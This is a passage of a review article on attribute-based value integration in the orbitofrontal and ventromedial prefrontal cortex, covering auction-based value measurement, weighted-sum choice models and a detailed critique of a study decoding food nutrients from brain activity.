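# Attribute-based value integration in orbitofrontal and ventromedial prefrontal cortex

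## Value, attributes and the brain regions involved

Value-based choice means choosing among options according to how much one wants each. Someone deciding between an apple and a chocolate bar might compare their taste, sugar content, price or size. In research on such choices, an *attribute* is any property of an option that affects how much someone wants it. *Subjective value* is how much the person wants the option as a whole. It is subjective because one person can want the same chocolate bar more than another does, and the same person can want it more before lunch than after. Some authors call it "goal value" or "stimulus value".

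A popular model treats an option's subjective value as a weighted sum of its attributes. Neuroscientists have looked for neural signals of the attributes and of their combined value mainly in two neighbouring regions at the bottom of the frontal lobe, the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC). Most of the human evidence comes from brain scans of people looking at things they had rated, chosen or bid for, very often snacks.

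### Measuring value

A rating is the quickest measure. The participant looks at a picture of a food and marks on a scale how much she would like to eat it. Her answer has no consequences for her, though, and the wording of the question can change what the rating measures. In *Economic value in the Brain*, a meta-analysis of published brain-imaging results, Newton-Fenner, Hewitt and colleagues (2023) point out that liking a reward (finding it pleasant) differs from wanting it (being motivated to get it), and that the two rely on partly different circuitry. A study that asks how attractive a product is may therefore not measure the same thing as one that asks what people would give up for it.

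Choices are closer to what the theory describes. A participant who takes the apple over the chocolate bar presumably wants it more at that moment, and if she does so on nine trials out of ten, her preference is probably stronger than if she does so on six. But a single choice shows only which option she prefers, not by how much, and people may choose carelessly when they never receive what they pick. Hypothetical questions also have a known bias, since people say they would pay more than they do when the purchase is real.

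The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak auction, named after the three authors who described it in 1964, deals with both problems. It measures a participant's *willingness to pay* for each item, which is the most money she would give up to get it, and it gives her a reason to report that amount honestly. She enters one bid for an item, and a computer then draws a price at random. If her bid is at least as high as the price, she buys the item at the drawn price. If it is lower, she buys nothing. A laboratory protocol for foods, *Studying Food Reward and Motivation in Humans*, gives each participant £3 and lets her bid in steps of 10p on a series of pictured foods. The experimenter selects one round at the end, and only that round counts, so she can treat every round as if it were the only one.

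Suppose a chocolate bar is worth £1.50 to a participant. Her bid determines whether she buys it but doesn't affect the price. If she bids £2 and the computer draws a price of £1.80, she pays 30p more than the bar is worth to her. If she bids £1 and the computer draws £1.20, she misses the chance to buy it for 30p less than it is worth to her. If the price falls outside the gap between her bid and £1.50, the result is the same as if she had bid £1.50. So no other bid can leave her better off than bidding £1.50, and some can leave her worse off.

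Real bidders often don't bid their true value. When Späth (2023) had participants sell a virtual object whose value he had announced to everyone, very few gave that value. Their stated values did rise with the true value, however, which matters more for most brain studies because the researchers want to know whether a signal increases with bids. Newton-Fenner and colleagues note that the argument for honest bidding also fails for some goods, including lotteries.

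### Where the regions are

The OFC is the underside of the frontal lobe, just above the eyes. The vmPFC is the lower middle part of the lobe, where the two hemispheres face each other. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (dlPFC) is on the upper outer surface, well away from both. In *Food Decision-Making*, van Meer, Charbonnier and Smeets (2016) list self-control and monitoring consequences among the dlPFC's functions.

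Anatomists divide the cortex into numbered areas according to how the cells are arranged. Rolls (2023), in *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala*, assigns areas 11 and 13 to the medial OFC, area 12 to the lateral OFC, and area 14 and two parts of area 10 to the vmPFC. Other papers define the vmPFC differently. *Stability or Plasticity*, a review of the medial frontal lobe, includes the inner parts of areas 11 and 12 but leaves out area 10. *The ventromedial prefrontal cortex and emotion regulation* (2022) leaves out areas 11 and 12 but includes area 25 and pieces of 24 and 32. Bartra, McGuire and Kable (2013), in *The valuation system*, searched a region they called vmPFC, part of which their brain atlas labels "medial orbitofrontal".

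The same patch of cortex may be called either vmPFC or OFC. Imaging researchers give positions in millimetres on a standard brain, measured sideways from the midline, then forwards, then upwards. Bartra and colleagues found their strongest value effect at the time of decision at (−2, 40, −8), and Newton-Fenner and colleagues found their main peak at (−2, 40, −12). Both groups called the location vmPFC. In a further analysis, Newton-Fenner and colleagues list a peak exactly halfway between those two points, at (−2, 40, −10), as OFC. Citations can also change the name. Tang and colleagues (2014) credit an earlier auction study with finding willingness to pay in the vmPFC, but the term used in that study was "medial orbitofrontal cortex".

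This matters for claims that the two regions have different functions. Newton-Fenner and colleagues suggest that the OFC may deal with liking and the vmPFC with willingness to pay, partly because their main cluster did not include the medial OFC. That inference is weak because the labels are only two millimetres apart. In *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* (2021), Rolls instead proposes that the OFC represents value on a continuous scale and the vmPFC takes part in choosing between values. Testing this requires using coordinates rather than region names. Contrasts between the *lateral* OFC and the midline regions are safer, since these are centimetres apart.

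### What the imaging methods can show

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures neural activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. When neurons in an area fire more, the signal there rises by about 1 per cent, according to van Meer and colleagues. The scanner measures this signal in small blocks of tissue called voxels, each of which contains a very large number of neurons. If half of those neurons fire more for a valuable food and half fire less, the total signal may hardly change.

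The commonest analysis is a regression of the signal on a rating or bid. In its simplest form the researcher fits, for each voxel,

signal on trial *t* = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × bid on trial *t* + noise,

after allowing for the few seconds by which blood flow lags behind the neurons. The number *b*₁ is the neural coefficient. If it is reliably above zero across participants, activity in that spot rises with the bid. That is all it shows, and the rise can have other explanations. Bartra and colleagues stress one of them. A response to arousal is U-shaped: strong for delicious things, strong for disgusting things and weak for dull ones. In an experiment with only pleasant foods, a U-shaped response and a true value response both go up, and the regression cannot separate them.

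Decoding uses patterns of activity across many voxels. The researcher trains an algorithm on part of the data to predict a variable, such as the bid, from the pattern. The algorithm gives each voxel a number, called its decoder weight, and the researcher tests the predictions on held-out data. This test is essential because an algorithm with hundreds of voxels and a few dozen trials can fit pure noise perfectly. If the predictions succeed, the pattern contains information about the bid, even where average activity does not change with the bid. Successful decoding does not show whether the rest of the brain uses that information.

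A decoder can also succeed by detecting something correlated with its target. If people like fatty foods, an algorithm trained to detect fat may really be detecting liking. *A Neural Mechanism in the Human Orbitofrontal Cortex for Preferring High-Fat Foods* (2023) tested for this problem. The study decoded participants' bids for foods from the OFC, as well as the foods' sliding friction, a physical measure of how slippery they are. Friction could still be decoded after everything that varied with the bids was removed from it, so it was not just a proxy for value.

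Connectivity analysis tests whether the signals of two regions become more tightly coupled during a task. A researcher might test whether activity in the dlPFC predicts activity in the vmPFC better when a label marks a food as unhealthy than when it does not. Motoki and Suzuki (2020), in *Extrinsic Factors Underlying Food Valuation in the Human Brain*, warn that the usual regression-based version cannot test direction, so a positive result could mean that either region influences the other or that a third region drives both.

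None of the three methods shows cause. Activity that correlates with value might help produce the choice or be a by-product of a computation elsewhere. Testing this requires disturbing the region or studying people in whom it is damaged, and such evidence is much more limited. Motoki and Suzuki describe one example, in which the Coke label did not alter the preferences of patients with vmPFC damage. This suggests the region is needed for a brand to affect what people like. In rats, however, *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018) reports the result stated in its title. The paper describes the causal evidence for the OFC in economic choice as sparse and attributes this to the difficulty of such experiments in humans and monkeys.

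### One scale for unlike goods

Economists usually assume that every option, whether a sandwich or a concert ticket, has a place on a single scale of value. *Representations of Value in the Brain* (2015) explains that they do so because choices need not be consistent without such a scale. A person might prefer the sandwich to the ticket, the ticket to £10 and £10 to the sandwich, each for a different reason. The *common-currency hypothesis* applies the economists' assumption to the brain, proposing that activity in the vmPFC puts unlike goods on one scale so that they can be compared.

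In an early and influential experiment, *Orbitofrontal Cortex Encodes Willingness to Pay in Everyday Economic Transactions*, Plassmann, O'Doherty and Rangel (2007) scanned 19 hungry people while they placed real bids in the auction for the right to eat different foods. Activity in the medial OFC and the dlPFC rose with the bids. On some trials the experimenters told participants what to bid, so they didn't have to work out what the food was worth to them. Activity was more strongly related to willingness to pay when participants chose their own bids, so the relation is unlikely to come only from looking at nice food. In a follow-up, *Appetitive and Aversive Goal Values Are Encoded in the Medial Orbitofrontal Cortex*, Plassmann, O'Doherty and Rangel (2010) extended the design to foods that people wanted to avoid and found that the same two regions also tracked the value of those foods.

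These were all foods, however, which makes them limited evidence for a common currency. Newton-Fenner and colleagues summarise two experiments that went beyond food. Chib and colleagues (2009) used money, trinkets and snacks, and reported a shared representation of their value in the vmPFC. McNamee and colleagues (2013) found a value code in the medial prefrontal cortex that was the same for different categories of goods, but also codes in the medial OFC and vmPFC that depended on the category. Taken at face value, their result suggests that the brain uses both a common scale and separate scales, though they scanned only 13 people.

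The broadest test is still the meta-analysis by Bartra and colleagues, which covers 206 fMRI studies and 3,857 participants. For every point in the brain, they calculated the percentage of studies that reported a peak within 10 millimetres and compared it with what random scatter would give. They left out analyses that searched only a chosen region, since those can find peaks only where the researchers already expected them. Of the 200 studies that reported activity rising with value, 112 had a peak in the vmPFC, compared with 12 of the 77 that reported activity falling with value. Both kinds of effect clustered in the anterior insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, as one would expect if the region responds to arousal.

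| What the studies looked at | Studies with a vmPFC peak |
|---|---|
| Value while the person was deciding | 22 of 27 |
| Value when the outcome arrived | 72 of 140 |
| Money, on arrival | 46 of 82 |
| Drinks, smells, music, faces or arousing pictures, on arrival | 17 of 33 |

Bartra and colleagues then looked for regions that showed more positive than negative effects of value, at both decision and outcome, and for both money and more immediate rewards. Only the vmPFC and the ventral striatum, a structure deep below the cortex, met all these criteria.

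This is good evidence that value signals appear in nearly the same place in very different experiments, but weaker evidence for a common currency. The method uses the locations of peaks but not the sizes of effects, and two studies can report peaks within 10 millimetres of each other even if the signals come from different neurons. The comparison of money with other rewards also used only data from when people received them. A common currency has to operate earlier, while people are still choosing, and the pooled data do not test that directly.

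Newton-Fenner and colleagues pooled only auction studies, 24 in all, with 731 participants. The largest cluster was again in the vmPFC, with 17 studies contributing. Five studies contributed to a cluster in the right dlPFC, which showed up more when people bid inside the scanner than when they bid outside it. That would fit a role for the dlPFC in the act of bidding more than in value as such, but only eight studies had people bid outside the scanner, and the team thinks it may be too early for strong conclusions.

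In *Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making* (2023), epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes took part in a snack auction. Electrical activity rose with subjective value in the OFC and at many other cortical and subcortical sites. Some OFC sites also responded to the value of snacks offered earlier. If value signals are this widespread, finding one in the vmPFC does not by itself show that values are combined there.

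Reviewers disagree about whether the brain uses a common currency for value. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023) doubts that it does, but accepts that activity in the vmPFC/OFC and striatum tracks the subjective value of money, smells, tastes, faces and natural scenes. The dispute is over what this activity implies. In *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, Sripada (2026) defends the hypothesis against three objections: that some routes to action bypass value, that dissimilar psychological systems do not share a currency, and that people's preferences shift with context in ways a fixed scale would not allow. He answers partly by distinguishing versions of the claim. A currency may operate while a person makes a decision or while they learn from the results, and it may rank the options themselves or work at a level above them. He also distinguishes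 models of a mechanism in the head from axiomatic models.

That last distinction seems right, and it means that less depends on the brain data. A person can choose as if she had one scale even if no area of cortex holds it. Most experiments on attributes use choices among snacks, and explaining those choices does not require so strong a hypothesis. Taste and health only need to count towards the same decision about the same food.

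## The weighted-sum model and how its weights are estimated

In the weighted-sum model, taste and health count towards the same decision because each contributes to a single number. An option with attributes *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on has the subjective value

*V* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + …

Each weight *w* is how much value changes when its attribute increases by one point. Goh and Stevens (2021) call the model the weighted additive rule and describe it as, in effect, a regression model. They present it as a rule for choosing well, but researchers also use it to describe how people actually choose. Lee and Hare (2021) note that researchers usually assume people compute an overall score for each option as a weighted sum. The basic model cannot represent an attribute that begins to count later than another, or two attributes that are worth more together than separately.

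### From value to choice

Suppose someone rates foods for taste and health from −2 to +2, and that her weights are 0.6 for taste and 0.2 for health.

| | Taste | Health | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | +2 | −2 | 0.6 × 2 + 0.2 × (−2) = 0.8 |
| Apple | +1 | +2 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.0 |

If she always took the more valuable food, she would take the apple every time. Real people are less consistent than that, so the model needs a second part that turns a difference in value into a probability. The usual choice is the logistic rule:

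P(apple) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(*V*apple − *V*chocolate)))

β is the choice sensitivity. When β is zero, she chooses at random, and as it increases, she chooses the better food more reliably. With β = 2, the difference of 0.2 is multiplied to give 0.4, and she chooses the apple about 60 per cent of the time. With β = 10, she would choose it about 88 per cent of the time.

If the health weight is zero and nothing else changes, the chocolate is worth 1.2 and the apple 0.6. With β = 2, she then chooses the apple only about 23 per cent of the time, even though the foods taste the same to her as before and she still knows which one is healthier.

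### Working backwards from choices

Researchers infer the weights from participants' ratings and choices. *An Open Dataset of Human Electroencephalographic and Behavioural Responses to Food Images* (Chae, Grootswagers and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical procedure on a large scale. The 117 participants rated 120 pictured foods for healthiness, tastiness and how much they would like to eat them. About a week later, each participant made 300 choices, one for every possible pair of 25 foods, most of which they had said they were willing to eat.

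With data like these, a researcher can run a logistic regression of the choices on the differences in ratings. The logistic rule becomes a sum once it is written in terms of log odds (the logarithm of the chance of choosing the apple divided by the chance of choosing the chocolate):

log odds = β*w*taste × (taste difference) + β*w*health × (health difference)

The apple is one point worse than the chocolate on taste and four points better on health. With the weights above, the log odds are 1.2 × (−1) + 0.4 × 4 = 0.4, as before. The regression therefore returns 1.2 and 0.4, which are the weights multiplied by the sensitivity.

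Some studies estimate the weights differently. In *Relationships Among Dietary Cognitive Restraint, Food Preferences, and Reaction Times*, participants compared each food with a reference food on a scale from "strong no" to "strong yes", and the researchers fitted an ordinary linear regression for each person. *Shared Dynamics of Food Decision-Making in Mother-Child Dyads* regressed each person's liking ratings, rather than choices, on their taste and health ratings.

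The estimates can differ greatly between situations. In *Healthy decisions in the cued-attribute food choice paradigm have high test-retest reliability*, the first-session coefficients were 1.22 for taste and −0.02 for health when people chose naturally. Cues to think about health lowered the taste coefficient by 0.73 and raised the health coefficient by 1.22. A change in sensitivity alone could not explain this, because it would scale both coefficients by the same factor.

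*Do Disadvantageous Social Contexts Influence Food Choice?* reports three laboratory experiments, each with an analysis of the trials in which one food was tastier and the other healthier. The taste coefficients were 0.53, 1.08 and 1.45, and the corresponding health coefficients were 0.98, 0.51 and 0.03. A point of health counted nearly twice as much as a point of taste in one experiment and hardly at all in another, so it makes little sense to speak of a single weight that people give to health.

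### What choices cannot reveal

Weights of 1.2 and 0.4 with a sensitivity of 1 predict the same choices as weights of 0.6 and 0.2 with a sensitivity of 2, because only the product of each weight and the sensitivity enters the formula. No amount of data can distinguish the two sets. Analysts therefore fix one of the values, often by setting the sensitivity to 1. They can also express the weights in money by dividing them by the size of the weight on price, which cancels out the sensitivity. If the price of a food has a weight of −0.4 per pound, then a point of taste weighing 0.6 is worth £1.50 and a point of health weighing 0.2 is worth 50p. *logitr* (2022), which describes a software package for fitting such models, fitted both versions to the same yogurt purchases, and both predicted about 37 per cent of them correctly.

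This limits comparisons between people. If dieters have larger coefficients than non-dieters for both taste and health, they may care more about both or just choose more consistently. The ratio of the two coefficients is safer to compare, but it depends on the rating scales. If the woman in the example had rated healthiness from 0 to 100 instead of from −2 to +2, her health weight would be 25 times smaller, even if she made the same choices. People also use the same scale differently, and someone who avoids the ends of the scale will appear to give each point more weight.

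Correlations between attributes also make their weights harder to estimate separately. If the tastier food were always healthier by the same number of points, choices would determine only the sum of the two weights, and weights of 0.6 and 0.2 would fit as well as 0.1 and 0.7. Real correlations are weaker, so both weights can be estimated, but less precisely than if the attributes were uncorrelated. In a linear regression with two attributes, a correlation of *r* between them multiplies the standard error of each weight by 1/√(1 − *r*²), which is 1.17 when *r* is 0.52 and about 2.3 when *r* is 0.9.

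Leaving out an attribute is a more serious problem, because the remaining weights absorb part of its effect. Suppose the true weights are 0.6 for taste and 0.2 for health, but the researcher regresses value on taste alone. If each extra point of taste comes with half a point more health on average, the estimated taste weight is 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7. If it comes with half a point less health, the estimate is 0.5. In a logistic model, leaving out an attribute shrinks the other coefficients even if it is unrelated to the other attributes, because its effect on choices looks like noise.

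People may not be able to rate every attribute that matters. Tang, Fellows and Dagher (2014), in *Behavioral and Neural Valuation of Foods Is Driven by Implicit Knowledge*, had participants estimate the calories in 50 familiar foods and, on another day, bid for them. Average bids rose with the foods' true calories per gram (*r* = 0.66) but had no significant relation to the estimates. A model built on the participants' own calorie estimates would have missed this relationship. The evidence is weaker than the correlation suggests, because the contribution of true caloric density fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.057) in a regression that included retail price and estimated calories. Bids were also unrelated to liking, which is odd, though the researchers had picked foods that people generally liked, so liking varied less.

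Finally, attribute ratings may partly reflect how much a person wants the food overall. "How tasty is this food?" and "How much would you like to eat this food?" are nearly the same question. Someone who wants the apple partly because it is healthy may rate it as tastier for that reason, and the regression will then attribute some of health's influence to taste. One remedy is to replace ratings with measured properties. For example, Motoki and Suzuki describe a model that predicts the value of foods from a linear combination of their nutrients.

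Another check is to ask people how they choose. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues compared participants' reports with the process that best explained their choices. Across five studies, participants were often highly accurate, more so than a sample of decision scientists had predicted, although some were much less accurate than others. So if someone's reported and estimated weights disagree, the estimate may be the one that is wrong.

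### How far taste and health go together

Most of the measured correlations between taste and health ratings are near zero or positive. They would be negative if ratings followed the common belief that unhealthy food tastes better, which *Health and Pleasure in Consumers' Dietary Food Choices* (Petit, Merunka and colleagues, 2016) calls the "unhealthy = tasty intuition".

*Neurocomputational mechanisms of food and physical activity decision-making in male adolescents* calculated the correlation between taste and health across 60 foods for each of 38 participants. The mean was −0.02, but the standard deviation was 0.27. If the correlations were roughly normally distributed, about a third of the boys were above 0.25 or below −0.29. A model that left out health would therefore overstate the taste weight for some of them and understate it for others, and these errors would not show in the group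 average.

*Neural Signaling of Food Healthiness Associated with Emotion Processing*, a study of 37 participants, found a correlation of 0.52 between health and taste ratings across all the foods. The correlation was only −0.06 among foods that participants had rated healthy and −0.11 among those they had rated unhealthy, so an experiment that used only healthy snacks would have found almost no association. Most of the overall association came from the difference in mean taste rating between the two groups, which was 4.1 for healthy foods and 3.6 for unhealthy ones.

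The correlation also depends on how it is calculated. *Sugar labeling* gives a correlation of 0.19 over single judgements and 0.35 after averaging, as expected if averaging removes noise. The correlations for individual participants ranged from negative to positive. *Do hedonic- versus nutrition-based attitudes toward food predict food choices?* found a correlation of 0.12 between liking and perceived healthiness in children aged 6 to 11, but over only ten foods, too few to rule out a fairly strong correlation in either direction.

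The correlation between taste and health also depends on which foods researchers choose. Petit and colleagues started with 500 pictures that 236 people had rated on seven-point scales, and kept 64 healthy and 64 unhealthy foods. Both sets were tasty, with mean taste ratings of 4.38 and 4.52. Restricting an analysis to trials where taste and health conflict makes the differences in taste and health negatively correlated, because the tastier food is always the less healthy one. The problem grows with more attributes. *Food Folio by Columbia Center for Eating Disorders* found strong correlations among several of the attributes rated for 138 foods.

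These correlations are distinct from the weights. A person can think that healthy food tastes awful and still give health a large weight, in which case she will often eat food she doesn't enjoy. *Shared Dynamics of Food Decision-Making in Mother-Child Dyads* therefore calculates the weights and the correlation separately and treats them as independent.

### Choice weights, neural coefficients and decoder weights

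Papers in this field use the word "weight" for three different quantities. A *choice weight* is how strongly an attribute affects a person's choices, and each person has one for every attribute. The other two, *neural coefficients* and *decoder weights*, come from brain recordings. There is a neural coefficient for each attribute at each place in the brain, and a decoder weight for each voxel or neuron.

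Take the woman whose health weight is zero, and suppose a scanner records two voxels. Voxel A responds faintly to healthiness, and it also picks up a disturbance *d*, such as her heartbeat. Voxel B picks up only the disturbance:

A = 0.1 × health + *d*

B = *d*

A decoder can recover healthiness perfectly by subtracting B from A and multiplying by 10. For the apple, with a health rating of +2 and a disturbance of 0.5, A is 0.7 and B is 0.5, so the decoder computes 10 × 0.7 − 10 × 0.5 = 2.

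| | Voxel A | Voxel B |
|---|---|---|
| Neural coefficient for health | 0.1 | 0 |
| Decoder weight for health | 10 | −10 |

Her choice weight for health is still zero. The decoder weights are calculated without using her choices, and they are large because the signal is faint and has to be amplified. Voxel B has as large a weight as voxel A, although voxel B contains no information about health.

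The subtraction comes from Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. In another of their examples, the best possible classifier gives an uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one, because the two channels have correlated noise and the uninformative channel helps cancel the noise in the other. Using both raises the correlation with the correct answer from 0.83 to 0.92. They warn that a surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) calls a channel like B a suppressor and extends the warning to common methods for explaining machine-learning models.

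Haufe and colleagues proposed a correction for linear decoders, and *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* applies it to brain scans. The analyst multiplies the decoder weights by the covariance matrix of the recorded signals. In the example, if the disturbance is unrelated to healthiness, the results are proportional to the neural coefficients, which are 0.1 for voxel A and 0 for voxel B.

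Neural coefficients also need careful interpretation because, as Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) point out in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, a predictor's coefficient depends on which other predictors are in the model, unless the predictor is uncorrelated with all of them. If healthy foods also taste better, a voxel that responds only to taste will show a positive coefficient for health in any model without taste. Tang and colleagues dealt with this by entering estimated calories before true caloric density, so that any variation the two shared was attributed to the estimates. Activity in the vmPFC still rose with true caloric density.

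The three quantities are related, though, in a way that researchers can test. If activity in a region is proportional to overall value, its neural coefficients for taste and health should have the same ratio as the person's choice weights, three to one in the original example. People who give health more weight should also have a larger health coefficient there, relative to their taste coefficient. In a region that represents healthiness itself, the health coefficient need not vary with how much the person cares about health.

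### How well the model predicts

The best test is to estimate the weights from some choices and predict others. Most large tests use shop records, with attributes such as brand and price. *Scalable Bayesian estimation in the multinomial probit model* (2020) used probit models, which closely resemble the logistic model but have normally distributed noise. When buyers chose from a small set of margarines, the models predicted 62 to 63 per cent of held-out purchases, against 58 per cent for a naive benchmark. With a much larger set, the best model predicted 34 per cent and the benchmark 9.5 per cent.

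In that larger set, a version that treated the noise in each product's value as independent reached only 21 per cent, probably because the model omitted some attributes. If two margarines share an attribute missing from the model, such as a low-fat recipe, a buyer who likes one more than the model predicts will tend to like the other more too.

More recent studies use far more data, and much of their work is on making the calculation feasible. *Scalable Variational Inference for Multinomial Probit Models under Large Choice Sets* (2025) fitted a model with little more than a baseline and a price term for each brand to 1,070,436 pasta purchases, and predicted them better than a rival estimation method did. *Conjugating Variational Inference for Large Mixed Multinomial Logit Models and Consumer Choice* (2026) analysed 1,199,242 purchases of pasta and sauce from 381 stores. A model whose weights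 could vary predicted the choice of pasta substantially better than one with a single set of weights for everyone.

Laboratory results are harder to compare with these. Bhatia and Stewart report high accuracy in predicting choices among two or three familiar books, films or foods. The 37 per cent accuracy for yogurt in *logitr*, where guessing would give 25 per cent, was measured on the same purchases used to fit the model. In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, true caloric density alone accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in bids between foods, but this figure also comes from the data used for the fit, and the bids were averaged over participants.

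A model with the right weights can still predict a low percentage of choices correctly. In the first example, the participant chooses the apple 60 per cent of the time, so a researcher who knew the exact weights and predicted "apple" on every trial could be right at most 60 per cent of the time. *Over precise predictions cannot identify good choice models* (2022) makes this point about gambles. If someone chooses 20 tokens for certain on one occasion and a 20 per cent chance of 100 tokens on the next, a theory that always predicts the same choice must get one of the two wrong. Hard choices reduce the highest possible accuracy further, and a task that offers only foods the participant likes will include many of them.

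A weighted sum with fixed weights also implies that adding a third snack should not change which of the first two a person prefers. Psychologists have long reported exceptions. *Discussion of “Leveraging Cognitive-inspired Machine Learning to Understand Multi-attribute Preference Construction”* (Schwartzstein, 2025) comments on a machine-learning study in which models that ignored the other options predicted choices as well as models that took them into account. Schwartzstein suggests that the exceptions may come from the artificial displays, hand-picked options or low stakes of laboratory experiments, or that the way a problem is presented changes how people approach it. The study supports weights that stay the same across sets of options. It gives less support to a plain sum, because its models used nonlinear attributes, which allow a second point of sweetness to be worth less than the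 first.

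## Where separate attributes can be decoded

If the brain values a food by taking a weighted sum of its attributes, some region should carry signals for the separate attributes, and that region or another should carry the total. Suzuki, Cross and O'Doherty (2017), in *Elucidating the underlying components of food valuation in the human orbitofrontal cortex*, looked for both kinds of signal in 23 people, using the nutrients in 56 foods as the attributes.

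The researchers asked participants not to eat for three hours beforehand. In the scanner, participants saw a picture of a food for three seconds and then bid $0, $1, $2 or $3 for it in a Becker-DeGroot-Marschak auction. Each food appeared four times, and the researchers used the average bid as its subjective value. The foods included salami, plain yogurt, grapefruit and Kit Kats. Participants knew that every portion would cost about $4 in a shop, so they had little reason to bid more for foods that are usually expensive.

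After the scan, participants rated how much fat, sodium, carbohydrate, sugar, protein and vitamins each food contained, and how many calories. They hadn't been told about these questions during the auction, so the questions can't have made them think about nutrients while bidding. The bids could still have influenced the ratings. For example, someone who had bid $3 for a yogurt might later overrate its protein to justify the bid. Suzuki and colleagues think this unlikely because participants would have had to remember their bids and adjust their ratings to fit. The ratings also agreed well with the foods' actual contents.

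### Which nutrients predicted the bids

The researchers tested all 64 possible combinations of six nutrients, including a model with none. For each combination and each participant, they fitted a linear regression to 55 foods and predicted the bid for the one left out, then repeated this for every food. Fat, carbohydrate, protein and vitamins together predicted bids best. The average correlation between predicted and actual bids was about 0.45, so beliefs about nutrients accounted for roughly a fifth of the variation in a person's bids. A logistic version of the model sorted foods into the higher and lower half of a person's bids with 70 per cent accuracy.

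The evidence for exactly these four nutrients is not strong. In the supplement, the best model scores 0.481 (a transformed correlation), compared with 0.478 when sodium is added and 0.440 for the tenth-best model. Protein and vitamins appear in all ten top models, fat in eight and carbohydrate in six. Sugar probably did poorly because it overlaps with carbohydrate. Replacing carbohydrate with sugar made the predictions significantly worse.

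Suzuki and colleagues found that participants' beliefs about a food's nutrients predicted their bids better than its true nutrient content did. Calories, whether estimated or true, barely predicted bids, which is surprising because Tang and colleagues had found higher bids for foods with more calories per gram. The two results may be compatible. Tang and colleagues averaged bids over participants, which removes individual tastes, while Suzuki and colleagues predicted each person's bids and held the price of a portion constant.

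### Decoding the nutrients

The researchers trained a linear classifier to predict from the pattern of brain activity whether a food was in the higher or lower half of a participant's bids. They trained it on three of the four scanning runs and tested it on the fourth. They did the same for each of the four nutrients, using the participant's own ratings. The table gives one-sided *p* values for above-chance accuracy while participants were looking at the food.

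| | Lateral OFC | Medial OFC |
|---|---|---|
| Value | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Fat | 0.013 | 0.25 |
| Carbohydrate | 0.006 | 0.95 |
| Protein | 0.015 | 0.23 |
| Vitamins | 0.015 | 0.51 |

Value could still be decoded from both regions when participants entered their bids and when the screen confirmed them, but the nutrients could not be decoded from either region at those times.

This suggests that the lateral OFC carries attributes as well as value, while the medial OFC carries only value. The evidence about the medial OFC is weaker because the researchers compared each region with chance and not with the other region. A significant result in one region and a non-significant result in the other do not establish a difference between them. The researchers did rule out region size as an explanation. Their lateral region had 2,325 voxels and their medial region only 533, but random patches of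 533 lateral voxels were still enough to decode all four nutrients.

Nutrients could be decoded slightly above chance even from a region that carried only value, because nutrients and value are correlated. If a classifier in the medial OFC got value right 55 per cent of the time, and 60 per cent of foods fell in the same half for protein as for value, the value signal alone would identify high-protein foods with an accuracy of 0.55 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0.40, or 51 per cent. With 23 participants, that is very hard to distinguish from 50 per cent. The medial result is therefore consistent with a region that carries only value or one whose attribute signals are too faint for this experiment to detect.

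### What else the classifier could have detected

Because of the same correlation, a classifier trained on protein in the lateral OFC might be detecting value instead. To check, Suzuki and colleagues tried to predict value with classifiers trained on a nutrient, but these classifiers failed. They also removed everything that varied linearly with the bids from both the nutrient ratings and the brain responses, and retrained the classifiers. Carbohydrate, protein and vitamins were still decodable, while fat fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.07).

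The classifier could still decode fat, carbohydrate and vitamins when the researchers trained it on one half of the foods and tested it on the other, though the result for protein narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.087). This test addressed the possibility that the classifier had learned the patterns for individual foods, such as yogurt, rather than for nutrients. Half the foods appeared in runs 1 and 3 and the other half in runs 2 and 4, so a classifier tested on run 1 had already been trained on the same foods in run 3.

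Even if the classifiers detect something more general than single foods, all four might be detecting the same thing. To check this, the researchers trained a classifier on one nutrient and tested it on another. If the lateral OFC had a single signal, such as how filling a food is, a classifier trained on fat should also do well on protein. For five of the six pairs, accuracy was no different from chance. For fat and vitamins, it was significantly below chance, so the classifier tended to label vitamin-rich foods as low in fat.

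That result could come from one signal running from fatty to vitamin-rich, or from two separate signals for properties that rarely occur together. Participants' ratings of fat and vitamins had an average correlation of −0.44, so the researchers repeatedly drew sets of 42 foods in which the two were less closely related. Classifiers trained on each nutrient could still decode that nutrient (*p* = 0.048), but no longer predicted the other above or below chance. This favours two signals, but only slightly, since using fewer foods also makes any effect harder to detect.

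Finally, the researchers tried to decode eight simple features of the photographs, including brightness, contrast and the amount of red. They could decode all eight from the primary visual cortex but none significantly from either part of the OFC, although contrast and green came close to significance in the lateral part. These features are averages over the whole picture, so they don't measure shape or texture.

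None of these controls accounts for the type of food. The supplement sorts the 56 foods into fresh fruit and vegetables, meat and dairy products, cooked dishes, sweet snacks and salty snacks. A classifier that detected fruit and vegetables would classify foods well by vitamin content, including new foods, because a random half of the list nearly always contains some fruit. It would also tend to label vitamin-rich foods as low in fat. A classifier that detected meat, cheese and yogurt would do well on protein. The experiment shows that patterns in the lateral OFC differ between foods in line with people's beliefs about nutrients, but it can't show that the patterns represent the nutrients themselves.

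### Coupling between the two parts

If attributes are encoded in one place and total value in another, information has to pass between them. Suzuki and colleagues reasoned that a region that combines the attributes should encode value and, while a person is valuing a food, become more strongly coupled to the regions that encode each nutrient. They tested the site in each of the medial and lateral OFC where value was most decodable.

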